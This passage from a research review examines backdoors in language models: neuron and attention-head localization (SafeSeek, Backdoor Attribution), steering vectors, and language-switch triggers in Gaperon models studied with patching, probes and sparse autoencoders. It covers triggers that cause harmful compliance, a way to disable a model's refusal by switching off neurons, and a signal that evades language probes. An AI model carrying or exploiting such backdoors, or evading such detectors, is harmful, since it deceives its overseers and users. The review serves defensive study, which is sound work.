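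A rank-one adapter only adds multiples of one vector $u$, so it is no surprise that a single direction was enough once the adapter had worked. Testing the extracted vector is still informative, because it replaces the varying strength $v \cdot x$ with a constant. This change lowered the score by 9 points on insecure code and by 2 or 3 on the word game, so the variation was mostly unnecessary when there was no trigger for $v$ to detect.

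The vectors were specific to their tasks. When Bozoukov and colleagues trained the Qwen model separately on risky choices and on insecure code, a vector from one task produced a correct self-description on the other only 10 to 22 percent of the time. The cosines between the two tasks' vectors were also low, from −0.27 to 0.19. Low cosines alone are weak evidence that vectors do different things, since Wang, Engels and colleagues got quite different vectors when they retrained on the same mathematical function with new random seeds.

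### Where the condition sits

If the explanation of the backdoor vector is right, the original model already distinguishes the trigger from other text and the vector only connects that distinction to a choice, so the vector need not contain a trigger detector. The vector must still hold some information about the trigger, because $W_Q s$ has to match the trigger's key and a different trigger would generally need a different vector.

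Wang, Engels and colleagues go further and suggest that the model already represents the concepts being trained, such as risk, and that fine-tuning finds those representations. Some of their evidence fits this, since the words closest to one of their safety vectors were mostly about caution. But the vectors they trained for codenamed functions had little in common with the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations for the codename and for the real function.

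A vector can also work without recreating anything the model normally computes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examined steering vectors that changed verb tense in a Qwen model and produced Spanish translations in a Llama model. The tense vector was 77 times as long as the typical change in activations that the model itself makes for the task, and the translation vector was 26 times as long. Vectors of natural length had little effect. So the backdoor vector's success doesn't show that Gemma already linked the trigger to risk. Adding a large vector may have made the model use a value that had no such role before.

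In some backdoors, the weight change itself holds information about the trigger, rather than leaving the condition in the original model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) studies small models that agree with a user's wrong suggestion after a short phrase, and claims that the phrase can be recovered from the weights. By contrast, the language-switching triggers that Gaperon models learned in pretraining activate many attention heads that already handle the output language, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which cites Lasnier and colleagues.

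The 3,840 added numbers therefore reflect what this model lacked, and the same behavior could need a larger change in a model that doesn't distinguish the trigger as easily. Relying on distinctions the model already makes may also make a backdoor less precise, because any other phrase whose key aligned with the vector and whose value had a similar effect could set off the risky choice. Testing phrases that resemble the trigger would show how precise the backdoor is.

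## How small a part of the model must be disabled to stop the behavior?

Installing a backdoor in a clean model by training only a small adapter or vector puts an upper limit on how many parameters a backdoor needs. Researchers can also start from a model that already has a backdoor and look for the smallest part they can disable to stop the behavior. This search, called localization, usually requires the trigger, because researchers have to compare the model's behavior with and without it.

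### Learning which parts to switch off

Researchers first choose whether to search over weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers, and this choice limits what they can find. A search over heads will never find a neuron in an MLP, and disabling a whole layer also disables a lot of computation unrelated to the backdoor.

With a few dozen layers, researchers can disable each one in turn. Yu, Fu and colleagues wanted to search neurons, and by their broad definition an 8-billion-parameter model has more than a million of them, far too many to test every combination. Their method, SafeSeek, finds a combination by training. The model's weights stay frozen, and each neuron $u$ gets one adjustable number $z_u$ that sets a switch:

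$$m_u = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_u}}, \qquad \hat m_u = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_u > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

SafeSeek multiplies the neuron's output by $\hat m_u$, so the neuron either works normally or outputs zero. Because rounding leaves training no gradient to follow, SafeSeek runs the model with the rounded value $\hat m_u$ but updates $z_u$ as if the rounding had not happened. This method is called the straight-through estimator.

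The group learned two sets of switches at once. The switch $c_u$ decides whether a neuron stays in a cleaned model, which must answer normally with or without the trigger. The switch $b_u$ decides whether the neuron belongs to a backdoor circuit, which must produce the payload on triggered inputs while every other neuron is off. Training also minimizes a penalty:

$$\sum_u \big[\, c_u b_u + 0.5\,(1 - c_u) + 5\, b_u \,\big].$$

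The $c_u b_u$ term discourages the two parts from sharing neurons. The other terms discourage disabling neurons in the cleaned model and adding neurons to the circuit. Training used 100 examples and took about half an hour.

### Three backdoors in two models

Yu, Fu and colleagues implanted two other backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, besides the one that made the models refuse to answer after a certain phrase. In one, a two-letter string made the model comply with harmful requests. In the other, poetic style was the trigger, and the model misclassified news articles rewritten as poetry. The table shows attack success before and after disabling neurons, both on data like the training data and on a different dataset for the same task type. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

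| Model and backdoor | Neurons disabled | Attack success, similar data | Attack success, new data | MMLU score | Neurons that reproduce the backdoor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% | 68.8 → 67.2 | 1.7% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 69.4 → 67.9 | 1.7% |
| Llama, wrong label | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% | 69.7 → 66.4 | 8.9% |
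| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 75.5 → 75.7 | 6.8% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 76.1 → 74.6 | 3.2% |
| Qwen, wrong label | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% | 77.2 → 76.3 | 1.2% |

The percentages of disabled neurons aren't directly comparable, because the searches stopped at different levels of success. The refusal backdoor in Llama took the most neurons to remove, but it was the only one that disappeared almost completely. The search for Llama's wrong-label backdoor disabled a third as many neurons and left the trigger working on 30.1 percent of articles from a second news source. Removing that backdoor more thoroughly might have taken more neurons.

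Disabling the neurons usually reduced the model's ordinary abilities slightly. MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.3 points in five of the six cases. Implanting the backdoor sometimes did more damage than removing it. Qwen's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 90.0 to 80.3 percent when the group trained in the refusal backdoor, and disabling 0.18 percent of the neurons raised it to 86.3 percent.

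In Llama, 0.42 percent of the neurons is several thousand, each with at least 4,096 incoming weights, for a total of roughly 20 million weights or more. The single-neuron edit by Liu and colleagues implanted a working backdoor by changing 6,144 weights. Their payload was simpler and their model smaller, but disabling a neuron also removes everything it did, including any function it had before the backdoor was implanted.

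Disabling a small percentage of neurons can also stop behaviors other than backdoors. Yu, Fu and colleagues searched for the neurons behind Llama's refusal of harmful requests, which its developers trained into it. Disabling 0.32 percent of the model's neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8 to 96.1 percent and lowered its MMLU score by 5.5 points.

### When a broken model looks cured

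A model that can no longer write sentences will not produce the payload, so a broken model can look repaired if attack success is the only measure. This happened in SafeSeek's tests when Yu, Fu and colleagues left out the straight-through estimator. The search disabled only 0.10 percent of Llama's neurons, and attack success on the refusal backdoor fell to zero on both datasets. By those two measures, it did better than the successful search, which disabled four times as many neurons.

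But the model had collapsed. It scored zero on GSM8K and 25.9 on MMLU, about what guessing among four options would give. Its answers to triggered prompts shared no words with the reference answers. In the successful search, the word overlap rose from 2.9 percent in the backdoored model to 52.7 percent, close to the original model's 50.1 percent, which is good evidence that the cleaned model had gone back to answering the question. Any search for a small part to disable can go wrong in this way, because the neurons that matter most for all of a model's behavior also matter for the backdoor.

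### Why reproducing a backdoor takes more than removing it

In all six cases, the circuit that reproduced the backdoor was larger than the part whose removal stopped it, by a factor of between 4 and 64. A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose the backdoor runs through $r$ separate routes, each a chain of $n$ neurons that must all work. Then

$$\text{neurons to stop it} = r, \qquad \text{neurons to reproduce it} = n.$$

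If a behavior depends on a single chain of ten neurons, disabling one neuron stops it, but reproducing it takes all ten. If ten parallel chains of two neurons can each produce the behavior, stopping it means disabling one neuron in every chain, ten in total, while any one chain is enough to reproduce it. SafeSeek's results look like the first case, which suggests that the backdoors had few backup routes. The circuit that reproduces the behavior also has to do everything needed to write the payload with the rest of the model switched off.

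The simple model also predicts that the disabled neurons and the circuit share at least one neuron, since stopping the backdoor means breaking every chain. The overlap is very small. Yu, Fu and colleagues report that the neurons shared by the refusal circuit and the cleaned model make up 1.70 percent of Llama's neurons and 6.75 percent of Qwen's, almost exactly the sizes of the circuits themselves. The cleaned Llama model, which no longer refuses, therefore still contains at least about 97 percent of the circuit that can produce the refusals on its own. Allowing for rounding, at most about an eighth of the disabled neurons belonged to the circuit.

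The overlap figures are low only because the circuit is a small part of the model. Nearly all of the circuit is also in the model that answers normally. The group interprets the low figures as evidence that the circuit is separate from the model's normal abilities, but the figures don't seem to support that.

The cleaned model still contains most of the circuit but behaves normally, which has at least two possible explanations. The few missing neurons may have been essential, or the remaining circuit may still push the model toward the payload, but too weakly to override the normal answer. A much weaker push would be enough when everything outside the circuit is disabled, because there is no normal answer to override. If the second explanation is right, disabling 0.42 percent of the neurons left most of the backdoor in place but made it too weak to change the model's answer.

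The search may also have partly created the circuit, because choosing which neurons to keep is a form of training, and the search rewarded any selection that produced the payload. The harmful-compliance circuit in Llama worked on 100 percent of triggered inputs, compared with 90.6 percent for the full backdoored model. Running the same search on the original model would be a useful control. If it also found a circuit that responds to the trigger, the circuits that reproduce the behavior would be weak evidence of the backdoor's size.

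### Disabling attention heads

Before SafeSeek, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, had looked for backdoors in attention heads. They used rank-16 adapters to implant three similar backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and scored each head separately. They averaged the head's output over triggered inputs to get $\bar a$. Then they ran the model on an ordinary input $x$, replaced that head's output with $\bar a$ and measured how much more likely the payload $y'$ became:

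$$\text{effect} = P(y' \mid x,\, a = \bar a)^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

Here $|y'|$ is the payload's length in tokens, and the root turns the probability of the whole payload into a typical probability per token. Most heads had almost no effect, but one head near the end of Llama-2 raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20 percentage points on its own. The researchers then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero and measured attack success.

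| Model and backdoor | No heads disabled | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Yu, Zhou and colleagues state that disabling about 3 percent of the heads lowers attack success by more than 90 percent, but this is true of only two of the six backdoors. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen2.5, attack success fell by less than 10 percent, and it was higher with 32 heads disabled than with 16. In Llama-2-7B, 3 percent of the heads is about 32 heads, which contain about 67 million weights, or 1 percent of the model's total.

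The ranking method may explain some of the weak results. It scores heads by whether they can push the model toward the payload when added to an ordinary run, but disabling heads tests whether the backdoor still works without them. A head can pass one test and fail the other, especially if several heads do the same job. SafeSeek's search, which chooses heads in combination, did better on a similar backdoor. Disabling 3.61 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1 lowered attack success on the refusal backdoor from 100 to 6.6 percent, and to 14.4 percent on new data. The models and triggers were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

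Yu, Zhou and colleagues also added up the average outputs of the 32 top heads into a single vector and subtracted it from the activations at one layer. At the best layer, this lowered attack success from 75.8 to 0.4 percent for Llama-2's harmful-compliance backdoor, and from 91.9 percent to zero for Qwen2.5's wrong-label backdoor. When the trigger was absent, adding the vector activated the same backdoors 85 and 100 percent of the time. Vectors made from random heads changed attack success by at most about 10 points. The method worked much less well on Qwen2.5's harmful-compliance backdoor, where attack success never fell below 55.9 percent.

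These results depend on how one counts a success. An independent reproduction on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, got similar numbers for the refusal backdoor. It then used a language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. The original measure counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the exact refusal it had learned. With 32 heads disabled, Llama-2 often refused in slightly different words, such as "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry". Counting these refusals raised attack success from about 65 percent to about 99 percent, so disabling the heads had mostly just changed the wording of the refusals.

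The vector also did worse under the new measure. On Llama-2, the reproduction compared the share of good answers after the intervention with the share the model gave without a trigger:

$$1 - \frac{30.5\%}{65.6\%} \approx 54\%.$$

By this measure, the backdoor still had more than half its effect, although the exact refusal had almost disappeared. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 suppressed the exact refusal best, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. Disabling heads also made both models perform worse on ordinary prompts and refuse some harmless requests. In Qwen2.5, this damage began with only two heads disabled.

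The reproduction's main criticism seems right, although it is one person's project on one type of backdoor. Its judge made some mistakes but agreed with corrected human labels about 95 percent of the time. The criticism applies less to SafeSeek, where Yu, Fu and colleagues compared the cleaned model's answers with reference answers and tested its general ability.

### Early results from smaller models

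In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, which came before these larger searches, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) disabled whole attention and MLP modules. They used toy models of 338,000 parameters and GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million. A three-word phrase made the GPT-2 model write toxic text. They disabled a module by replacing its output with its average over inputs without the trigger, which disturbs the rest of the network less than setting the output to zero.

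In the toy models, replacing any one of the three MLPs stopped the backdoor. In GPT-2 Medium, the backdoor was weak to begin with, averaging a toxicity score of 0.29 on triggered inputs. Replacing a single MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the score to between 0.13 and 0.19, and replacing the MLPs in both layers 2 and 3 lowered it to 0.12. Modules after layer 8 had no significant effect. Replacing the first MLP reduced the score to zero, but the model stopped writing coherent text, so here too the score alone would have been misleading.

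Lamparth and Reuel then tried to restore the backdoor with matrices much simpler than an MLP. In the simpler toy model, a rank-one matrix in place of one MLP restored the full effect. In GPT-2 Medium, rank-two matrices in place of the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 raised the score only from 0.12 to 0.19. Part of what these MLPs contribute to a backdoor can therefore be very simple, but the matrices didn't reproduce everything the MLPs did, and they slightly worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text.

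### The most changed matrix and the most important one

When a backdoor is added by fine-tuning, researchers can check whether the parts of the model that changed most are the parts that matter most. Lelle did this with the adapters that label prompts as injections or benign. In these Qwen models, each MLP has two matrices that expand the input and one that compresses the result. One of the expanding matrices is a gate that controls how much of each neuron's value gets through. Poisoning the training data increased the average norm of the adapter's change by 2.91 percent for the gate matrices, more than for any other type of matrix, and by 1.87 percent for the compressing matrices.

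Lelle then applied activation patching to one type of matrix and four neighboring layers at a time, using one clean and one poisoned adapter. Before patching, the trigger worked on 22 of 30 test inputs (73.3 percent).

| Matrix patched | Growth in norm | Lowest attack success | Average over all 25 layer windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP gate | 2.91% | 10.0% (layers 17–20) | 37.1% |
| MLP compressing matrix | 1.87% | 3.3% (layers 18–21) | 27.6% |
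| Attention value matrix | 0.40% | 46.7% | not given |

Patching the compressing matrix reduced attack success more than patching the gate matrix, although the gate matrix had changed more. The lowest rates for the two differ by only two inputs out of 30, one success against three. The averages over all the layer windows are better evidence, and they show the same ranking. Patching the compressing matrix brought attack success below 30 percent in 13 of the 25 windows, compared with 6 for the gate. Lelle says the most important next step is to repeat the experiment with more seeds, since the ranking could vary with the adapter.

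The position of the compressing matrix probably explains much of the result. An MLP's entire output passes through this matrix, so patching the matrix's output also overwrites the effects of any changes to the gate. A matrix can therefore have the largest causal effect without having changed the most. The patching results are good evidence that the trigger's effect passes through MLPs in the middle and later layers of this model, but they don't show how much each matrix within an MLP contributes.

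### Locating a behavior and finding where it is stored

Peter Hase and colleagues raised a more general version of this problem in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Earlier researchers had used patching to trace facts to particular MLP layers, then edited the facts there. Hase and colleagues found that edits in other layers could also change the facts, and that the tracing results didn't help predict which layer was best to edit. Similarly, disabling a component can stop a behavior that the component doesn't store.

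The objection applies to backdoors too. Lamparth and Reuel in effect tested it when they froze single MLPs of GPT-2 Medium during poisoned fine-tuning. Freezing the MLP in layer 2, where they had located part of the backdoor, lowered the toxicity score from 0.29 to 0.14. Freezing the one in layer 13, 16 or 22 lowered it to between 0.12 and 0.14, although disabling modules that late in the finished model had made no significant difference. They point out that training with a frozen part may lead to a different backdoor. Either way, the backdoor's location in one trained model was a poor guide to which parts to freeze during training.

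SafeSeek gives a partial answer. Yu, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned only the neurons in the refusal circuit, leaving 98.0 percent of Llama's parameters and 94.2 percent of Qwen's unchanged. Attack success fell to zero in both models, as it did with ordinary LoRA training, and GSM8K scores were about the same as with LoRA. Knowing the circuit's location let the researchers repair the models with far fewer adjustable parameters, but they don't compare the circuit with an equally large random set of neurons, so the experiment can't show that the location made the difference.

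Their results also partly support Hase's side. Disabling one set of Llama's neurons stopped the refusal backdoor, and so did retraining another set that shared few if any neurons with the first, so neither set can be the only place where the backdoor is stored.

For backdoors that come from fine-tuning, researchers could test more directly whether the located neurons store the backdoor. They could restore those neurons' original weights, instead of switching the neurons off, and leave the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged. If the backdoor stopped working, the changes to those weights would be necessary for it. If it kept working, the neurons would have been passing on a signal that depended on changes elsewhere.

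## Does the trigger use its own circuit or the model's existing ones?

A backdoor may have its own parts of the network, or it may use parts that the model also uses for ordinary work. In the second case, a count of every parameter involved in the backdoor may consist mostly of parameters that do ordinary work. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers in the Gaperon models take over attention heads that normally control the output language, but Yu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors they fine-tuned into Llama and Qwen models are separate from the parts responsible for normal abilities.

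The Gaperon models suit this question because researchers can also study the payload, writing in French or German, without the trigger. The models are also better at French than German. German makes up less than 1 percent of the training text, yet according to *Gaperon* the German trigger works almost as often as the French one. It switched the language 89.6 percent of the time in the 1.5B model (which later papers call 1B), 98.3 percent in the 8B model and 99.0 percent in the 24B model.

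### Recognizing the trigger

To find where a model recognizes the trigger, Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake Latin triggers for each language. Each fake had the same number of tokens per word as the real trigger, so the model had to recognize the exact phrase to tell them apart. They ran the model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, patched in activations from a run with the real one, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how much more likely this made the first token of a French or German continuation. The trigger's effect formed within the first 7.5 to 25 percent of the layers. In the 24B model it formed within the first four to seven layers, so the number of layers involved did not grow in proportion to the network's depth.

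Kulumba and colleagues studied this step more closely for the French trigger in the 8B model. They scored each run by the logit difference $LD$, the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. They then replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, restored one component at a time to its normal value and calculated

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

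Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the last position in the text. None of these heads restored more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the ten strongest together restored 20 to 25 percent. Recognition of the trigger is therefore spread over many heads.

The model also learned a looser condition than the exact phrase in its training data. Four of the five other orders of the three words worked about 96 percent of the time, almost as often as the original, while the full reversal worked 69.8 percent of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries almost eliminated the effect, and the model favored French over English on only 12 percent of the shuffled prompts. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together, since a sum doesn't depend on order.

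These early heads could be a circuit specific to the backdoor, but neither group tested this. A model also has to assemble rare names from several tokens in ordinary text, and the same heads may do that.

### Heads shared with ordinary French and German

The evidence for reuse comes mostly from later layers. Lasnier and colleagues looked for trigger heads and language heads among each model's attention heads. To find the trigger heads, they patched each head's average output under the real trigger into runs with a fake one. They found the language heads without any trigger, by patching each head's average output on French passages into runs on English passages, and did the same for German, Italian and Spanish. In each case they kept the ten heads whose patched outputs most raised the probability of a continuation in the right language.

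The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap. It is the number of members they share divided by the number of different members they have in total:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{X}{20 - X} \quad \text{for two sets of ten that share } X.$$

If five of the ten trigger heads are also language heads, the two sets contain 15 different heads and the index is 5/15, or 0.33. Across the three models and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the sets shared three to six heads out of ten. In the 8B model, the two sets shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, for an index below 0.01. The chance that they would share five or more is less than one in a million.

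Random sets are a weak baseline, though, because heads near the output may have large effects on many kinds of text and would then appear in both lists whatever the payload was. Comparing the trigger heads with the heads for an unrelated ability, such as arithmetic, would test this. Pairs of ordinary languages are a better comparison, and their indices reached 0.67, or eight shared heads. The overlap between trigger and language is a little smaller than this largest overlap between two languages.

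A head could also appear in both lists while doing different things. Lasnier and colleagues checked this for the top shared head in each model by comparing its average output after the trigger with its average output on ordinary text in the same language. The cosines were between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where the cosine was 0.13. Cosines between French and German were closer to zero, so the head seems to carry information about a particular language. But for French in the 8B model, the cosine was only 0.37, which means that about a seventh of one output's squared length lies along the other.

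The index also ignores how much each head contributes. In the 8B model, the French trigger heads that are also language heads include one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. When Kulumba and colleagues patched whole components of the same model, the MLP in the last layer restored about 62 percent of the French signal and attention in layer 17 about 22 percent, though the second figure varied a lot between prompts. They found no other component between layers 8 and 30 that contributed to the signal. The shared heads therefore probably account for a small part of the effect, although the two groups used different corrupted inputs and output measures.

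A test by Lasnier and colleagues supports this. They disabled the shared heads and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. For German, disabling these heads raised perplexity more than disabling random ones, with or without the trigger. For French, it had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. Their explanation is that the models saw so much French in training that they have other ways of producing it. If so, the French trigger uses heads that the model can do without, and disabling those heads would not remove the backdoor.

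### A signal that language probes miss

In the 8B model, heads in the early layers recognize the trigger phrase, and the MLP in the last layer turns its effect into French output. Kulumba and colleagues found that the effect travels between these layers through a single position, the last one in the text. Replacing the activations there with corrupted ones stopped the switch to French at every layer they tested.

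The last-layer result was certain in advance, because the next-token prediction depends only on the activations at that position. The middle-layer result is more informative, because attention heads there could have rebuilt the signal from the trigger's tokens but did not. However, the replacement also overwrites everything else the model has stored at that position, and noise led to degenerate text in six of the ten cases the researchers examined. Replacing the trigger with common English words instead gave similar results, removing about 95 percent of the effect. The researchers did not measure the damage to ordinary French. Changing a single position is enough to stop the switch, but it may be a poor way to repair the model.

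The group also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each layer's activations to tell French from English. The probes identified ordinary French text in every layer. They classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers and as French only at the very end. Since the signal was present all along, Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it takes a "latent detour" in a direction perpendicular to the one that separates French from English.

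The claim that the trigger's direction is perpendicular to the French-English direction is less well supported than the probe result. The researchers calculated the French-English direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and the pairs gave a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal was best hidden, there was no stable French-English direction to compare with. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on the patching experiments instead.

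The probes may also have measured the language of the text so far rather than the choice of output language. They were trained on sentences already in French or English, whereas a triggered prompt is English text about to continue in French, so such a probe would correctly indicate English. Running the probes on ordinary requests to translate English into French would show whether the detour is specific to the trigger. If the probes indicated English there too, the trigger might be taking the same route as any other instruction to switch languages.

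### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used ordinary translation requests as a control when they looked for the trigger inside the 1B and 8B models. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j, \qquad h_j \ge 0.$$

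Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, and $h_j$ measures how active it is. The group trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention and the MLP, and on the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers that every layer adds to.

They first looked for features that activate on the last token of the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. Precision $P$ is the share of a feature's activity that occurs on triggers, and recall $R$ is the share of triggers on which it is active. The score $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$ is 1 for a perfect detector.

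They then tested whether the features controlled the switch. For ablation, they zeroed up to ten of the best detectors on triggered prompts and measured how much the switching rate fell. For steering, they added a single feature's direction to the activations on English prompts without a trigger and measured how often the model continued in the target language. Each test used 100 prompts and an automatic language detector. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model.

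| Target language | Part of the layer | Best $F_1$ | Switched by steering, no trigger | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

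Every part of the layer contained a nearly perfect detector, but only the features in the residual stream controlled the switch. In the best French run, the trigger worked on 82 percent of prompts after the autoencoder rebuilt the activations and on 3 percent after ablation. In the best German run, ablation lowered the rate from 92 percent to zero.

The path that Kulumba and colleagues traced suggests why. By layer 15, earlier layers have already written the trigger's signal into the residual stream. Layer 15's attention and MLP can respond to that signal and add to it, but deleting their contribution leaves the original signal in place. A component can therefore detect the trigger accurately without being needed for the hidden behavior. An auditor could use such a component to flag suspicious inputs, but editing it would not repair the model.

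The residual-stream figures come from the best of four such autoencoders that Antoun and colleagues trained at this layer for their main comparison. Another had a dictionary four times as large, but steering with its French features reached only 4 percent, and ablating them produced a fall of only 61 points. The other two rebuilt the activations so poorly that the French trigger stopped working before any ablation. Triggers appeared in about 1 percent of the successful autoencoders' training data, compared with 0.02 percent in the ordinary mixture. With the ordinary mixture, the largest fall after ablation was 38 points for French and 2 for German, so the method works best for someone who already knows the trigger.

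Inducing a behavior and stopping it can also require different features. In layer 8 of the 1B model, steering one feature made the model write French on 98 percent of prompts, but no ablation in that layer lowered the rate of triggered French by more than 5 points. The feature could be an ordinary French feature that the trigger does not use, or the model may have other ways to produce the same result.

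Features near the output can also seem important while having little effect on the behavior. In the last layer of the 8B model, the best French feature was active on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19 percent, and it mainly promoted common French words. A gradient-based estimate of influence ranked it among the top 20 features on 92 percent of prompts. Yet steering the layer's features produced French at most 3 percent of the time, and ablating them changed the triggered rate from 71 to 77 percent. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a choice made in earlier layers.

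### The German trigger

The German trigger works reliably, but the studies disagree about how. Kulumba and colleagues got "noisy, uninterpretable" patching curves for it and dropped it from their analysis. They suspect the model's German is too weak for their tools to identify a circuit. Lasnier and colleagues got a clearer result for German than for French when they disabled the shared heads, perhaps because the model has fewer alternative ways of producing German. Their patching also showed that in the 1B model, the German trigger's signal forms at an intermediate token and moves to the last token only around layer 12, much later than in the larger models.

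The steering results are the hardest to explain. In the 8B model, ablating trigger features completely stopped the switch to German, but adding one to a clean prompt almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because an autoencoder they trained on trigger-free text had a feature at the same layer that made the 8B model write German on 93 percent of prompts. The model therefore has a direction that can make it write German, and adding a trigger feature does not have the same effect.

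One possible reason is that the features partly detect triggers in general. In the autoencoder behind the best French result, the best detector for the French trigger was also the best detector for the German one. In the 8B model, 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared had at least one strong detector in common for the two triggers, while the 1B model had none. A direction that represents the presence of a trigger but not a specific language might lead the model to French because French is the foreign language it knows best. Ablating such a feature would stop both switches, as the experiments found. Antoun and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

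### Reuse against separation

Yu and colleagues describe the backdoor components they located with SafeSeek as "independent from utility circuits for reasoning and knowledge". As the previous section explained, the overlap figures do not support this, so the claim rests mainly on their finding that disabling well under 1 percent of the neurons stopped most of a backdoor's effect while lowering test scores only slightly. Their experiments differ in design from the Gaperon studies in nearly every respect.

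| Study | Backdoor planted in | Payload | Unit examined | Ordinary ability compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | Pretraining | French or German | Attention heads | The same languages without a trigger |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Pretraining | French | Layers, heads and positions | French sentences, for the probes only |
| Antoun and colleagues | Pretraining | French or German | Autoencoder features | Translation requests and ordinary text |
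| Yu and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Refusal, harmful compliance or a wrong label | Neurons, including those in attention | Mathematics, general knowledge and common sense |

The answer depends most on which ordinary ability the trigger is compared with. Lasnier and colleagues tested whether a trigger for French uses the parts of the model that produce French. The equivalent test for a refusal backdoor is whether it uses the parts that refuse harmful requests, and scores on mathematics and general knowledge don't measure this. Yu and colleagues located the neurons behind ordinary refusal in the same Llama model, but they compared both circuits with general ability and not with each other. A backdoor could share most of its parts with ordinary refusal and still be separable from mathematics, so the two conclusions are compatible.

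The searches also differed in whether they discouraged overlap. Lasnier and colleagues ranked the trigger heads and the language heads independently, so their method neither encouraged nor discouraged it. SafeSeek's training penalized neurons shared by the backdoor circuit and the cleaned model. A successful search of that kind shows that the backdoor and the model's other behavior can use separate neurons, which is useful for repairing a model, but it is weaker evidence that they do so when the model runs normally.

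Some of the remaining difference may come from whether a study searches over heads or neurons. An attention head in the 8B Gaperon model has room for 128 independent directions, so a trigger and ordinary French could share a head while using different directions inside it. The cosine of 0.37 for the top French head is consistent with this. If so, a search over heads would find reuse even though a search over neurons found separation, and both results would be correct.

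The effect of the training method is less clear. The Gaperon models saw each poisoned passage once during pretraining, among trillions of tokens from which they were also learning French. SafeSeek's backdoors came from fine-tuning a model that could already refuse, with eight passes over 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. Such a short run has little time to form new circuits, so if anything it should lead to more reuse than pretraining. However, neither group planted the same backdoor with both methods.

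The payload may matter more, because a language switch has to draw on the model's existing French, whereas the refusal backdoor returns one fixed reply that a few components could store or prompt on their own. Lasnier and colleagues limit their conclusion to language switches and leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits too.

The combined evidence suggests that the language switch uses both its own circuit and the model's existing ones. The model needs something specific to the trigger to recognize the phrase, and the features found by Antoun and colleagues suggest that some of this trigger-specific processing continues as far as the middle layers. After that, the signal leads to fluent French, which the model learned from ordinary text. The steering vector that made Gemma's risky choices depend on a trigger seems to have worked similarly, by connecting things the model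 already represented. But Antoun and colleagues selected features that respond to triggers and ignore translation requests, so their method can find parts specific to the backdoor but can't show how much of the whole backdoor they make up.

Comparing different payloads in the same model would help separate these explanations. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes such a design, with eight backdoors that each have a three-word trigger. Two switch the language, two make the text positive or negative, two force a fixed sentence and two change the letter case. The researchers remove one backdoor at a time and measure the attack success rates and activations of the other seven. If removing the French backdoor also weakened the German one but left the fixed-sentence backdoors intact, the two language triggers would probably share a route that depends on their payload. If it weakened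 all seven, they would more likely share the part that recognizes triggers.

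## Can the change be recognized from the weights alone?

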